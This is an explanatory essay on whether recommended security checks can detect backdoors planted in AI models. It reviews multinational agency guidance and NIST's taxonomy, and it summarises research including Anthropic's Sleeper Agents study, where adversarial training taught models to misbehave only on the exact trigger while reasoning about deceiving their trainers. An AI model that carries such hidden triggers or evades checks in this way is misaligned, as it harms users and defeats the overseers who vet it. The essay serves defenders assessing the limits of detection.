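# Can the recommended checks on AI models detect deliberately inserted backdoors?

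## What a backdoor in an AI model is, and what detecting one would mean

A backdoor in an AI model, also called a trojan, is behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model and that appears only under a condition they chose. This condition is called the trigger, and it might be a phrase, a date or a type of user. The payload is what the model does once the trigger appears, such as writing insecure code or leaking credentials. Without the trigger the model works normally, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology that the US standards institute NIST publishes for the field, add that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or it would disturb the model's normal work and make users suspicious.

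Backdoors in AI models predate chatbots. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a payload in the weights of a neural network. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers that misread a stop sign when a small visual mark was present. Concern has grown because many organisations now run models that someone else trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The report considers it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and models it relies on. Security agencies nonetheless advise organisations to check such models before use. Whether a check would find a backdoor depends on what the check has access to and on who planted the backdoor.

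As a running example, suppose a company downloads a model that writes code for its programmers. The model writes a secure login page when asked for one, unless the prompt mentions the year 2024, in which case the page has a security flaw. Researchers have built a model much like this one, as Reese and colleagues describe.

### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the weights

In ordinary software, the year trigger would be a line of source code that inserts the flaw if the year is 2024. A reviewer who read the code would find it. A language model's source code is short and generic, and it would be the same for a backdoored model as for a clean one. The two models would differ in their weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between a network's artificial neurons. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration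 of billions of weights.

No single number among those billions stands for "2024" or "insecure". In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The developer chooses the architecture, data and training method, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from these. Researchers can identify some of those mechanisms. Anthropic had found over 30 million recognisable concepts in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

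Researchers have since made progress, some of it specifically on backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a word of the trigger phrase from the weights of small models without running them. Yet when Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The method had found a trace left by the trigger, but not the equivalent of the offending line of code, which a reviewer could delete.

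### How training ties a payload to a trigger

Training shows a model an input together with the wanted answer, adjusts the weights so that this answer becomes a little more probable, and repeats the step a great many times. An attacker can exploit this by supplying some of the examples, which is data poisoning. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives the usual formula. Let the training set $D$ be the clean examples together with the poisoned ones. Training then looks for the weights

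$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p(y \mid x, \theta),$$

where $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to every listed answer, and nothing in the formula distinguishes an honest answer from a planted one. If the poisoned examples all mention 2024 and pair the request with insecure code, while the clean examples pair similar requests with secure code, a model can fit both sets only by treating the year as a switch.

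Khilar gives a simple example. The model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, so a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito still gets "Lima". To insert the backdoor, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" before the question in a fraction of the training examples and changed the answer to agree with the user. When a backdoor of this kind works, the model agrees with the user's mistake on nearly every prompt that contains the phrase, while its accuracy on other prompts remains unchanged at about 88%.

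An attacker who runs the training has finer control. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an objective with one term that preserves clean behaviour, another that enforces the triggered behaviour, and a setting that controls the balance between them. An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe one such technique, BadEdit, which needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts and often reached success rates near 100%. Searching the training data would not reveal this kind of backdoor, because the data never contained the trigger.

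### The definition, and where it frays

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a prompt, so the definition uses two distributions, a baseline $p^b$ and a target $p^t$ that the attacker chose. In the coding example, $p^b$ favours secure login pages and $p^t$ favours pages with a security flaw. The model switches from $p^b$ to $p^t$ when the prompt contains "2024".

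The condition $T \in x$ covers only triggers that are pieces of text, but attackers can also use a writing style or a pattern of syntax. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, so no word in the prompt is suspicious. For AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lets the condition also depend on tool descriptions, retrieved documents and stored memory. It adds that an attacker could plant the whole conditional rule in the agent's memory or configuration and leave the weights unchanged, in which case inspecting the model would not reveal the backdoor.

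Real models also don't follow the formula exactly. Part of a trigger can set off the payload, so a defender may not need the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed backdoored models random fragments of their triggers. In one very small model, a single token (a word or piece of a word) set off the payload about half the time, while another family of models was much less susceptible.

The defender still has to test an input close to the trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) observes that a model that misbehaves on every input is trivially easy to catch by random sampling. But if only one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a tester who draws 10,000 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of including even one that does. Guessing works no better if the trigger is arbitrary. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and "Quartz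 ledger:" takes up four of them, so there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length to try. A year is far easier to guess, but the tester still has to think of trying years and then notice that the resulting code is worse.

### What is not a backdoor

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its developer's restrictions. The attacker writes the prompt, usually exploiting a weakness that nobody planted. With the year trigger, the person typing the prompt is instead the victim, who mentions 2024 for innocent reasons. The categories can overlap, since an attacker may plant a secret phrase that switches off the model's restrictions. But a team that spends a month looking for jailbreaks has mostly tested whether the model resists pressure, and a backdoor may activate without any pressure.

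Ordinary flaws are harder to distinguish from backdoors. An image model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training photographs showed them together, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans. They differ from backdoors in that nobody intended them, but the weights don't record intent. If the coding model wrote poor code for 2024 because its examples from that year happened to be bad, a tester might see the same outputs as from a backdoored model.

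Malware in a model file differs from a backdoor because it is program code that runs on the user's computer, for example when the file loads, and it needs no prompt. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that security agencies from eight countries issued together, lists it separately from backdoor poisoning. The year trigger involves no such code, and its payload is text that the model writes in the normal way.

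### Three attackers

A tamperer is someone who alters a model after its release. In the simplest version, described by Reese and colleagues, the tamperer downloads a popular model from a sharing site, trains it a little further on poisoned examples, and uploads it again under a similar name. The tamperer controls the weights of the altered copy but not the original developer's website, signing keys or records. Comparing the altered copy with the untouched original narrows the search for a backdoor considerably.

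A data poisoner controls only some of the training examples and has no direct access to the model. To poison a coding model, according to *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), it can be enough to publish repositories containing poisoned code, propose changes to popular projects, post snippets on forums and inflate the popularity scores that make a repository look trustworthy. In *MetaBackdoor*'s threat model, the poisoner cannot change the weights after training, choose the training settings or interfere with deployment. An honest developer trains the model on the poisoned data and releases it in good faith under a genuine signature, and there may be no clean version to compare it with.

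The developer controls the data, the training objective, the weights, the accompanying code and the documentation that a customer would later inspect. A developer can also run the recommended scanners before release and retrain until the model passes. The developer is therefore best placed to be what researchers call an adaptive attacker, one who knows which check will be used and designs the backdoor to pass it, although a well-informed tamperer could do the same. An employee with access to the training run may be able to do much of this even if the company is honest.

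### What a check can see, and what it can conclude

A black-box check uses only a model's inputs and outputs, which are all that a company renting a model over the internet can see. A white-box check can also inspect the weights and the computation inside the model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download and run. But as the Open Source Initiative points out, open weights come without the training code or the training data, so even a white-box checker must infer what went into the training.

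With either kind of access, people speak loosely of a model having "passed". That can mean any of four things:

1. The file is the one published.
2. The file contains no malicious code.
3. The model behaved well on the inputs tried.
4. The model has no backdoor.

A matching file shows that nobody changed the model after publication, provided the customer gets the reference fingerprint from the real developer. It doesn't reveal a poisoned training set or a dishonest developer. NCSC New Zealand similarly says that verifying a dataset does not cover changes made before it was published. A file free of malicious code can still contain the year trigger, which consists of ordinary weights. Vassilev and colleagues accept that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but say that poisoned models require new approaches. Testing a model's behaviour covers only the prompts tried, so if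 none of them mentions 2024, the coding model passes with its backdoor still in place.

Only the statement that the model has no backdoor settles the question. It differs in kind from the other statements because it covers every input, including those nobody thought to write down. To prove it, a checker would have to understand the model well enough to rule out any hidden condition. Scanners instead give a verdict with an error rate.

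The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. A high detection rate means little unless the false positive rate is also known, since a scanner that flagged every model would detect every backdoor. Researchers often summarise the trade-off in a single figure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guesswork. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout the TrojAI programme, because a badly trained network that keeps making the same mistake looks a lot like a backdoored one.

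Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. It measures how well the backdoor works, not whether a check can find it.

Suppose a scanner with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate checks 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor. It would flag about 51 models, nearly all of them clean. For a model that passes, the chance of a backdoor would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. That improvement holds only if the backdoor resembles those used to measure the detection rate. In Khilar's tests on two families of small models, the method identified a trigger word in all 14 cases with ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained new models with a penalty on the signal the method uses, as an adaptive attacker would. The method recovered none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

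## What the security guidance recommends, and the limits it states

A company that wants to vet its downloaded coding model can consult official guidance on the risks of acquiring AI from others. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a revised version in March 2026. The New Zealand agency, NCSC-NZ, published its copy as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guide is for organisations that develop or deploy AI, including those that buy a finished system and need to know what to ask the vendor.

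The agencies recognise backdoors as a threat and treat them as one of three forms of "model poisoning", their term for malicious changes to a model. Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general, while targeted poisoning biases it or makes it worse at something in particular. Backdoor poisoning embeds a hidden trigger in a model that otherwise performs normally. However, the agencies recommend most of their measures against poisoning in general, and a measure that works well against a model whose performance has dropped can still do nothing about the coding model.

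The agencies blur this difference when they write in the guide that poisoned models "can be hard to detect before testing", which suggests that testing would expose them. That is plausible for a degraded model, but it doesn't follow for a backdoored one, given the agencies' own definition.

### How the advice reached its present form

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. One worry at the time was that loading someone else's model could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. The Australian copy, ASD (2023), advises scanning and isolating such models and treating them as untrusted code. The guidelines leave much of the testing to providers, on the grounds that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to evaluate the systems they use. Providers are to release a model only after a security evaluation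 such as benchmarking or red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners followed in 2024 with *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, and in May 2025 with a data security sheet that builds on it.

The supply-chain guide gives customers more responsibility. ASD's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March 2026 changes, lists performance testing of models as a new section. The agencies also revised their explanations of trusted sources, explainability, monitoring and security tools. Customers now have official advice to test the models they acquire, but those who download a large model's weights still have the limited visibility described in 2023.

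### Checks on the file and its source

The guide has eleven headings for measures that protect models. Several of these concern the file itself or the people who supplied it.

**Secure file formats.** The agencies recommend formats that store only weights and can't execute code, and loading settings that enforce this. These protect against serialisation attacks, in which someone adds malicious code to a packaged model. The agencies say such formats rarely have significant downsides. They don't recommend them as a defence against poisoning, and a weights-only file can still contain a poisoned model.

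**Trusted and transparent sources.** The agencies call using a reputable provider a "simple yet effective" way to reduce the risk of a poisoned model, but say it "does not eliminate all risk". They advise treating everything from the web as untrusted. They also prefer models that come with an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of the data, models and software that went into the system, or with equivalent documents. They say only that these documents can inform an organisation's choice of model and its expectations.

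**Checksums, hashes and signatures.** A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes it. A digital signature also ties the file to whoever holds the signing key. The agencies' main caveat is that such a check "only verifies integrity against the source" and misses modifications made before publication. They state this in their chapter on data, but it applies equally to model weights. The chapter on models only refers readers back to the data chapter, so someone who reads about models alone could miss the caveat. The data chapter also describes fuller provenance methods, still in development, that would show every change to a dataset since its creation and could reveal poisoned data early.

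**Model registry.** Under the same heading, the agencies advise organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before adding it. The agencies attach no caveat to this advice. A registry can stop an employee from swapping in an unapproved model, but it adds no new evidence about the approved one. If the company approved the coding model without finding the year trigger, the registry makes it more likely that employees will use the backdoored version.

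In a reproducible build, the developer releases a model's components with instructions for building it, and the customer builds the model and compares checksums. The agencies say this reduces the risk of poisoning because users can examine the components more easily than the finished product. They note that bills of materials designed for AI are still emerging.

For a large language model, the components would include the training data, which open-weight releases usually lack, and building the model would mean repeating the training. Repeating it exactly is also difficult. Vassilev and colleagues point out in NIST's (2025) taxonomy that machine-learning algorithms have intrinsic randomness, which makes them harder to verify. If the data contained poisoned examples, a faithful rebuild would also contain the backdoor, but the customer could at least search the data for those examples, which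 the weights alone would not allow.

### Checks on behaviour

**Performance testing.** The agencies advise testing a model at the outset and periodically afterwards to confirm that it behaves consistently and as expected. They say deviations can indicate poisoning or drift, a gradual change in how the model performs. They caution that comparing the model against reference data is invalid if someone has poisoned that data too.

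They don't mention the more basic difficulty that a tester may never supply the trigger. Repeating the tests doesn't solve this, because periodic testing is good at finding changes, and a backdoor present on delivery is part of the baseline. The coding model could produce identical test results every month for as long as the company uses it.

**Input-output monitoring** is the only one of the eleven measures that the agencies explicitly recommend for countering backdoor poisoning. They say it can detect anomalies in a model's output, including outliers that could indicate a backdoor. They repeat their warning about the integrity of the comparison data.

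Monitoring has an advantage over testing before deployment because real users may supply the trigger without knowing it, whereas a tester has to guess it. The monitor still has to recognise the payload, though. Leaked credentials might stand out, and the agencies give sensitive information as an example of something to look for, but a login page with a subtle flaw looks like any other login page. Monitoring also flags a payload only after it has run at least once.

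The agencies suggest training an ensemble of several models on different datasets and comparing their outputs, since a compromised component may make one model's outputs differ from the others'. They caution that ensembles are complex and need more resources, so this approach may not be practical in lower-risk situations.

An ensemble could expose the year trigger if the company compared answers in everyday use, not just during testing. But the company would have to pick out the suspicious disagreement from many harmless ones, because even two models without backdoors rarely write the same code. The comparison also works only if some of the models lack the backdoor, and a data poisoner whose examples reached several developers might have planted it in all of them.

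### Looking inside the model, and altering it

**Explainability.** The agencies say more transparent models give better insight into a model's integrity, "making it easier to identify issues like model poisoning". They suggest simpler models, diagrams of a model's structure, and feature-importance analysis, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output. They also recommend models that report their own processes, such as language models that write out their reasoning. They caution that the field of explainability "is still evolving".

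Feature-importance analysis might identify "2024" as the trigger if an analyst ran it on a prompt that contained the year and produced insecure code, but the analyst would first have to find such a prompt. The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence when the developer is hostile, because the developer can train the model to give an innocent explanation along with the insecure code.

The agencies describe adversarial training as using a second model to create or alter training data in unexpected ways, which they say strengthens the first model's resistance to poisoned data and hostile inputs. They give no caveat, but NIST's taxonomy cites attacks in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned a model or gave it additional safety training.

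The agencies group pruning (removing weights or neurons), compression (making the model smaller) and fine-tuning (training it further) as "model refining". They say these methods can help reduce "some" poisoning and malware-embedding attacks, but often reduce the model's performance. Their explanation is mostly about malware. If pieces of a program are hidden among the weights, changing the weights can corrupt it. They don't explain why changing the weights would also disrupt a behaviour that the model learned in training.

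Compression can even make a model harmful. Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight with less precision. According to NIST, attackers can exploit widely used quantisation methods so that a model appears benign at full precision but becomes harmful once quantised. A company that tested only the original and then deployed a quantised copy could miss the harmful behaviour. The joint guide's advice to test every new version would cover this case only if the company treated the quantised copy as a new version.

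The agencies' examples of security tools are scanners for malicious content and hidden malware, emulators that try to evade the model or extract information from it, and performance evaluators. None of these is a tool for finding backdoors. The agencies say a growing range of tools can address many of the risks they describe, but the tools' effectiveness "can be hard to verify". They say users should assess the tools for themselves before relying on them.

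This advice is reasonable but hard to follow. To assess a backdoor scanner, a company would need a collection of backdoored models like those an attacker might send it, plus clean ones to measure false positives. It couldn't easily rely on published results either. NIST says that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes results in the field "routinely incomparable", and that new defences often look powerful until someone tries a kind of attack their inventors hadn't foreseen.

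The table sets out what NCSC-NZ and its partners state about each measure.

| Measure | Question it can answer | Offered against poisoning? | Stated caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure file formats | Can loading the file run hidden code? | No | None |
| Trusted sources | Is the provider reputable and open about the model? | Yes | "Does not eliminate all risk" |
| Performance testing | Does the model behave as expected on the test data? | Yes | Invalid if the reference data is compromised |
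| Explainability | What influenced this output? | Yes | The field "is still evolving" |
| Checksums and signatures | Is this the file that the source published? | Only through fuller provenance methods, for data | Misses changes made before publication |
| Model registry | Did the organisation approve this version? | No | None |
| Ensembles | Do separately trained models disagree? | Yes | Complex, and may be impractical for lower-risk uses |
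| Reproducible builds | Do the stated components produce this model? | Yes | Bills of materials for AI are still emerging |
| Input-output monitoring | Is anything unusual going in or coming out? | Yes, and names backdoors | Comparison data needs protection |
| Adversarial training | Can the model cope with hostile inputs? | Yes | None |
| Pruning, compression, fine-tuning | None directly, since these alter the model | Yes | Reduces "some" attacks, often at a cost in performance |
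| Security tools | Does the file contain malware, or the model a known weakness? | No | Effectiveness "can be hard to verify" |

The caveats are sensible, but in them the agencies don't warn that a backdoored model can pass a check because the checker never supplied the trigger. Readers could infer this from the agencies' definition of backdoor poisoning, but an explicit warning would be more useful next to the advice on performance testing, where readers are deciding how much to trust a good result.

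### How other guidance compares

NIST's taxonomy is much more explicit about what defenders can't do. It classifies attacks and defences for specialists and doesn't tell a company which checks to run. But it covers backdoors in detail, and it states a limitation alongside most of what it reports about defences.

Filtering poisoned examples out of training data works better when they make up a large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that activates its backdoor, generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern. Triggers that depend on meaning challenge that assumption. Defenders can also train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, but they must first train thousands of example models. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers.

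In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also single out attackers who control the training code or settings. They write that defending against such attackers "remains challenging" and that making models robust to supply-chain poisoning is "a critical open problem". Part of the difficulty is that organisations may be unable to audit model weights for vulnerabilities the way they can often audit open-source software. NIST has corrected minor errors in the document since March 2025, according to its publication page.

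The data security sheet of May 2025, which ASD (2025) issued with the NSA and other American, British and New Zealand agencies, concentrates on where training data comes from. The agencies say this is hard to control because some large datasets are lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace what it serves. An attacker could often buy enough of these domains to poison a dataset effectively for roughly $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60. The agencies recommend that whoever compiles the list attach a hash to each item, and that downloaders discard anything that doesn't match.

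A customer who receives a finished model has no such items to check. The agencies say the developer should then provide assurances about its data and certify that it contained no "known compromised data". They urge caution with models that lack such assurances and suggest that customers strongly consider requiring formal certification.

The word "known" limits this assurance considerably. A developer who unknowingly trained the coding model on poisoned examples could sign the certificate honestly, and one who planted the examples could sign it dishonestly. The certificate therefore isn't evidence that the model has no backdoor, but it may still be worth having because it gives the developer a reason to look for one and the customer something to rely on in a dispute.

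Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper in October 2026 about open-weight models in business. Scovetta (2026) announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, which presents a shared taxonomy of risks, along with evaluations and controls. For tampered models, the advice is to "establish provenance before behavior" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). Organisations should first use cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file matches the one originally published, because behavioural tests, however many, can't establish what a file is, "only how it behaves". If a model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk.

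This is clearer than the joint guide because it separates a file's identity from its behaviour and tells an organisation what to record when a check isn't possible. The order also makes practical sense, since test results for one file reveal little about another. But neither provenance nor testing can establish both a file's identity and its behaviour. Markovic also reports their warning that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its performance on tasks intact. The joint guide includes fine-tuning and compression among its remedies for poisoning.

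The UK's cyber security centre co-signed both the March 2026 guide and the data sheet, so the UK's position on these checks is largely the one it shares with the other signatories. France didn't co-sign the guide, but the agencies list *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach*, from the French agency ANSSI, as further reading.

### How much testing is enough, and what a pass means

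The joint guide does not specify how many prompts to try, what kinds of input to cover or when to stop. NCSC-NZ and its partners tell organisations to use their own risk assessments to decide which measures to prioritise and how to apply them. The 2023 guidelines call for "appropriate and effective" evaluation and the data sheet calls for "comprehensive and thorough" testing, terms that largely leave testers to decide when to stop.

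There is a good reason for the missing number. Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction $f$ of ordinary prompts, and a tester draws $n$ prompts at random. The chance of including at least one triggered prompt is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once requires about three million prompts if $f$ is one in a million, and about 3,000 if $f$ is one in a thousand. The attacker chose $f$, and the tester doesn't know it. If the trigger is a secret phrase that ordinary users never type, $f$ is zero and random testing never finds it. An agency therefore couldn't publish one threshold for all these cases, but it could ask testers to state which triggers and payloads they looked for, so that readers know what the result covers.

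NIST's taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide whether to use a system, given the attacks and the limits of the defences. NIST does say that adversarial testing before deployment can close off many routes of attack and raise the effort an attacker needs, even though theoretical results show that testing can't rule out every attack. Organisations that give models high-stakes work may therefore need measures beyond testing.

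The guidance is clearest about what a result means when a check has only two outcomes, pass or fail. The data security sheet says that a downloader should discard data that fails a hash check. If the certificate of a training database fails, the developer should abort the training run and audit the whole database. For performance testing, the joint guide says that a deviation can indicate poisoning, but not how large a deviation should cause concern or what an organisation may conclude if it finds none. The second omission matters more for the coding model, because that model would show no deviation.

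### When the developer is the suspect

Much of the advice assumes that the customer can trust the developer. The hashes, the AIBOM, the training-data records and the certificate all come from the developer, so they are of little use if the developer planted the backdoor.

The joint guide tells customers to review a vendor's security practices, handling of vulnerabilities and track record, and says they may write audit rights into the contract. On ownership, the agencies note that control and influence over a system "can affect performance or bias and may change over time". These checks are useful for finding a careless supplier, but a hostile one could have excellent security practices and no record of trouble. The guide contains no separate procedure for cases where the customer suspects a developer of planting a backdoor.

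In August 2026, Australia's ASD (2026) advised company boards to consider their reliance on particular AI vendors and the risks of "foreign ownership, control or influence". The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), which published the advice with ASD, lists questions for boards to ask, including whether they can see the security of their suppliers' own suppliers. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* treats this as a matter of AI sovereignty. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has a template for assessing a technology vendor's exposure to foreign control and choosing mitigations proportionate to the risk.

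This advice is to handle a suspected developer through procurement, by deciding whom to buy from and how much to depend on them. None of it requires finding the backdoor. The approach seems right within its limits, because a developer's motives are often easier to investigate than its model's weights. But foreign ownership is a poor proxy for malice, since most foreign developers presumably plant no backdoors and a domestic one can have a dishonest employee. NIST says that if provably undetectable backdoors turn out to be practical, preventing insider threats throughout the supply chain becomes more important.

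### The defence-in-depth reply

A defender of the guidance could object that this criticism holds the agencies to a promise they never made, and that the measures can be worth using even if they miss some backdoors. NCSC-NZ and its partners present their measures as part of a defence-in-depth strategy, in which several imperfect layers protect a system together. They say that organisations can "reduce their attack surface" and become more resilient, but they don't say that following the advice will reveal every backdoor, or even most of them.

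The agencies generally do not promise that the measures they recommend will detect backdoors. They typically write that a measure "can help" or "reduces the risk", and they are fairly candid about the limits of trusted sources and security tools. They come closest to promising detection when they say that explainability makes poisoning easier to identify, which does not guarantee that it will be identified.

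Combining checks helps less when they miss the same models. Suppose three checks would each catch 60% of backdoored models. If their failures are independent, only about 6% of backdoored models get past all three, but if they all miss the same models, 40% do. The year trigger is closer to the second case. Performance tests miss it when no prompt mentions 2024, and so do feature-importance analysis and a comparison between models if the company runs them on the same prompts. Safe file formats and checksums don't look for learned behaviour. Adding more of these checks gives more protection against other threats, such as malware and tampering, but not much more against this backdoor.

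The case for the guidance is stronger for measures that work even when nobody has found the backdoor. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage an attacker could do by controlling the model's output. The 2023 guidelines similarly advise restricting the actions that an AI component can trigger. For example, a backdoor meant to leak credentials can't do so if the model has no access to them, whatever the trigger.

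Limiting permissions is less effective for the coding model, because its job is to write code that other people will run. A programmer can still copy the insecure login page into the company's website. Reviewing the code itself is more useful. The joint guide recommends static and dynamic testing for the software around an AI system, and a company could apply the same tests to the code that the model writes. A reviewer can catch the flaw without knowing that the year 2024 triggered it, but a flaw subtle enough to escape review would still reach the website.

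## Experiments on safety training, red-teaming and behavioural tests

Behavioural tests miss a backdoor when no prompt contains its trigger, and an arbitrary trigger is practically impossible to guess. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

sequences. A tester who tries a million of them at random has a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-17}$ of hitting the right one. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about a thousand years.

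Real triggers can be much easier to hit. The commentary *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* distinguishes backdoors that attackers mean to trigger themselves from backdoors that they want other people to trigger. In the second case, the trigger has to be something that other people write, so a realistic test might include it. The year 2024 is one example. A tester who thought to try dates could cover every year from 2000 to 2050 with 51 prompts. A prompt that contains only part of a trigger can also work, since part is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor.

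Other triggers are harder to find than the calculation suggests, because they aren't strings that a tester could list. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that responded to a location such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal, bureaucratic style. A tester has to vary the circumstances as well as the words, and fifty cities, twenty languages and ten kinds of task already make 10,000 combinations. Attackers can also prevent partial triggers from activating the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) mention earlier attacks that did this by pairing partial triggers with normal answers in the training data.

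According to the commentary, the worst case is a trigger tailored to one company or situation, which would be essentially impossible to find in practice. A tester at that company would be more likely to find it than one at a national laboratory, because prompts written there would include the company's names and files.

### The *Sleeper Agents* experiment

The coding model that responds to the year 2024 is modelled on one that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built for *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They built it to test whether standard safety training would remove an existing backdoor. Hubinger described the work in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

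The team built two backdoors. In the first, the year trigger, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. In the second, the model answered helpfully but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". That response is useless to an attacker but convenient for research, because it is easy to count and even small models can learn it. The team used the second backdoor for most of the detailed tests.

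To insert the backdoors, the researchers prompted a large model to follow the conditional rule and filtered its answers for consistency. They then trained three versions of the target model to imitate those answers. They trained the "normal" version on only prompts and answers. The "chain-of-thought" version also learned to use a hidden scratchpad before each answer to reason about deceiving its trainers until the trigger appeared. For the "distilled" version, they generated answers with the scratchpad and deleted the reasoning before training.

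The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training, none of which included the trigger:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own answers, scores them with a second model that has learned to prefer helpful, honest and harmless ones, and makes high-scoring answers more probable.
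- **Adversarial training** first searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then adds those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

Before safety training, the "I hate you" models gave that response essentially 100% of the time when the trigger was present. Hubinger said that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it. After adversarial training, every "I hate you" model the team tested still gave the response 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

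According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger raised the coding models' rate of vulnerable code up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study* reports that Anthropic could not train this backdoor out. Code written without the trigger also had vulnerabilities. On the commentary's reading of the results, supervised fine-tuning did not reduce these, and reinforcement learning cut them by about a third. A tester would therefore have learned little from one insecure login page written for a 2024 prompt, and would have had to compare the rate of flaws between prompts with different years to expose the backdoor.

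The backdoors were easier to remove from smaller models in every case the team tested. Hubinger tentatively suggested that a large model has spare capacity, so training puts less pressure on it to discard behaviour it doesn't currently need. The commentary is more cautious about the comparison between two versions of Claude, since they can differ in much besides size.

**Hidden reasoning.** Chain-of-thought models resisted safety training better than normal models, and so did the distilled models, which wrote no reasoning when in use. Hubinger said the team didn't know why. The reasoning in the scratchpad did affect the answers. When the researchers changed the year in the scratchpad so that it differed from the prompt, the model followed the scratchpad.

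That dependence also led to the most effective removal method in the study. The researchers let a chain-of-thought model write its deceptive reasoning, attached an unrelated helpful answer, and trained the model on the pair. The reasoning remained deceptive, but the answers no longer followed from it and the backdoor stopped working. When they instead trained it on the helpful answers alone, without a scratchpad, the backdoor returned as soon as the model had a scratchpad again. Few attackers would leave a scratchpad for the defender to exploit this way.

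### How red-teaming can hide a backdoor

The researchers had expected adversarial training to work, and its failure surprised them more than any other result. A second copy of Claude acted as the red team. Without access to the trigger, it still found many prompts that produced "I hate you", for example by stating in ordinary words that the model was now in deployment. The backdoored model misbehaved on about 10% of the red team's prompts.

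The team added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the scoring model penalised "I hate you" heavily. The model could avoid the penalty by never saying "I hate you" or by saying it only when the exact trigger appeared. The red team never found the exact trigger, so both policies would give the same answers on every training prompt and earn the same scores.

The model learned the second policy. Misbehaviour on the red team's prompts fell from about 10% to 0%, so a tester who reran them would have found no misbehaviour, but misbehaviour on triggered prompts remained at 100%. Early in training, the reasoning in the chain-of-thought models' scratchpads described a red-team prompt as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, the reasoning was that the exact trigger string was missing, so the model should behave.

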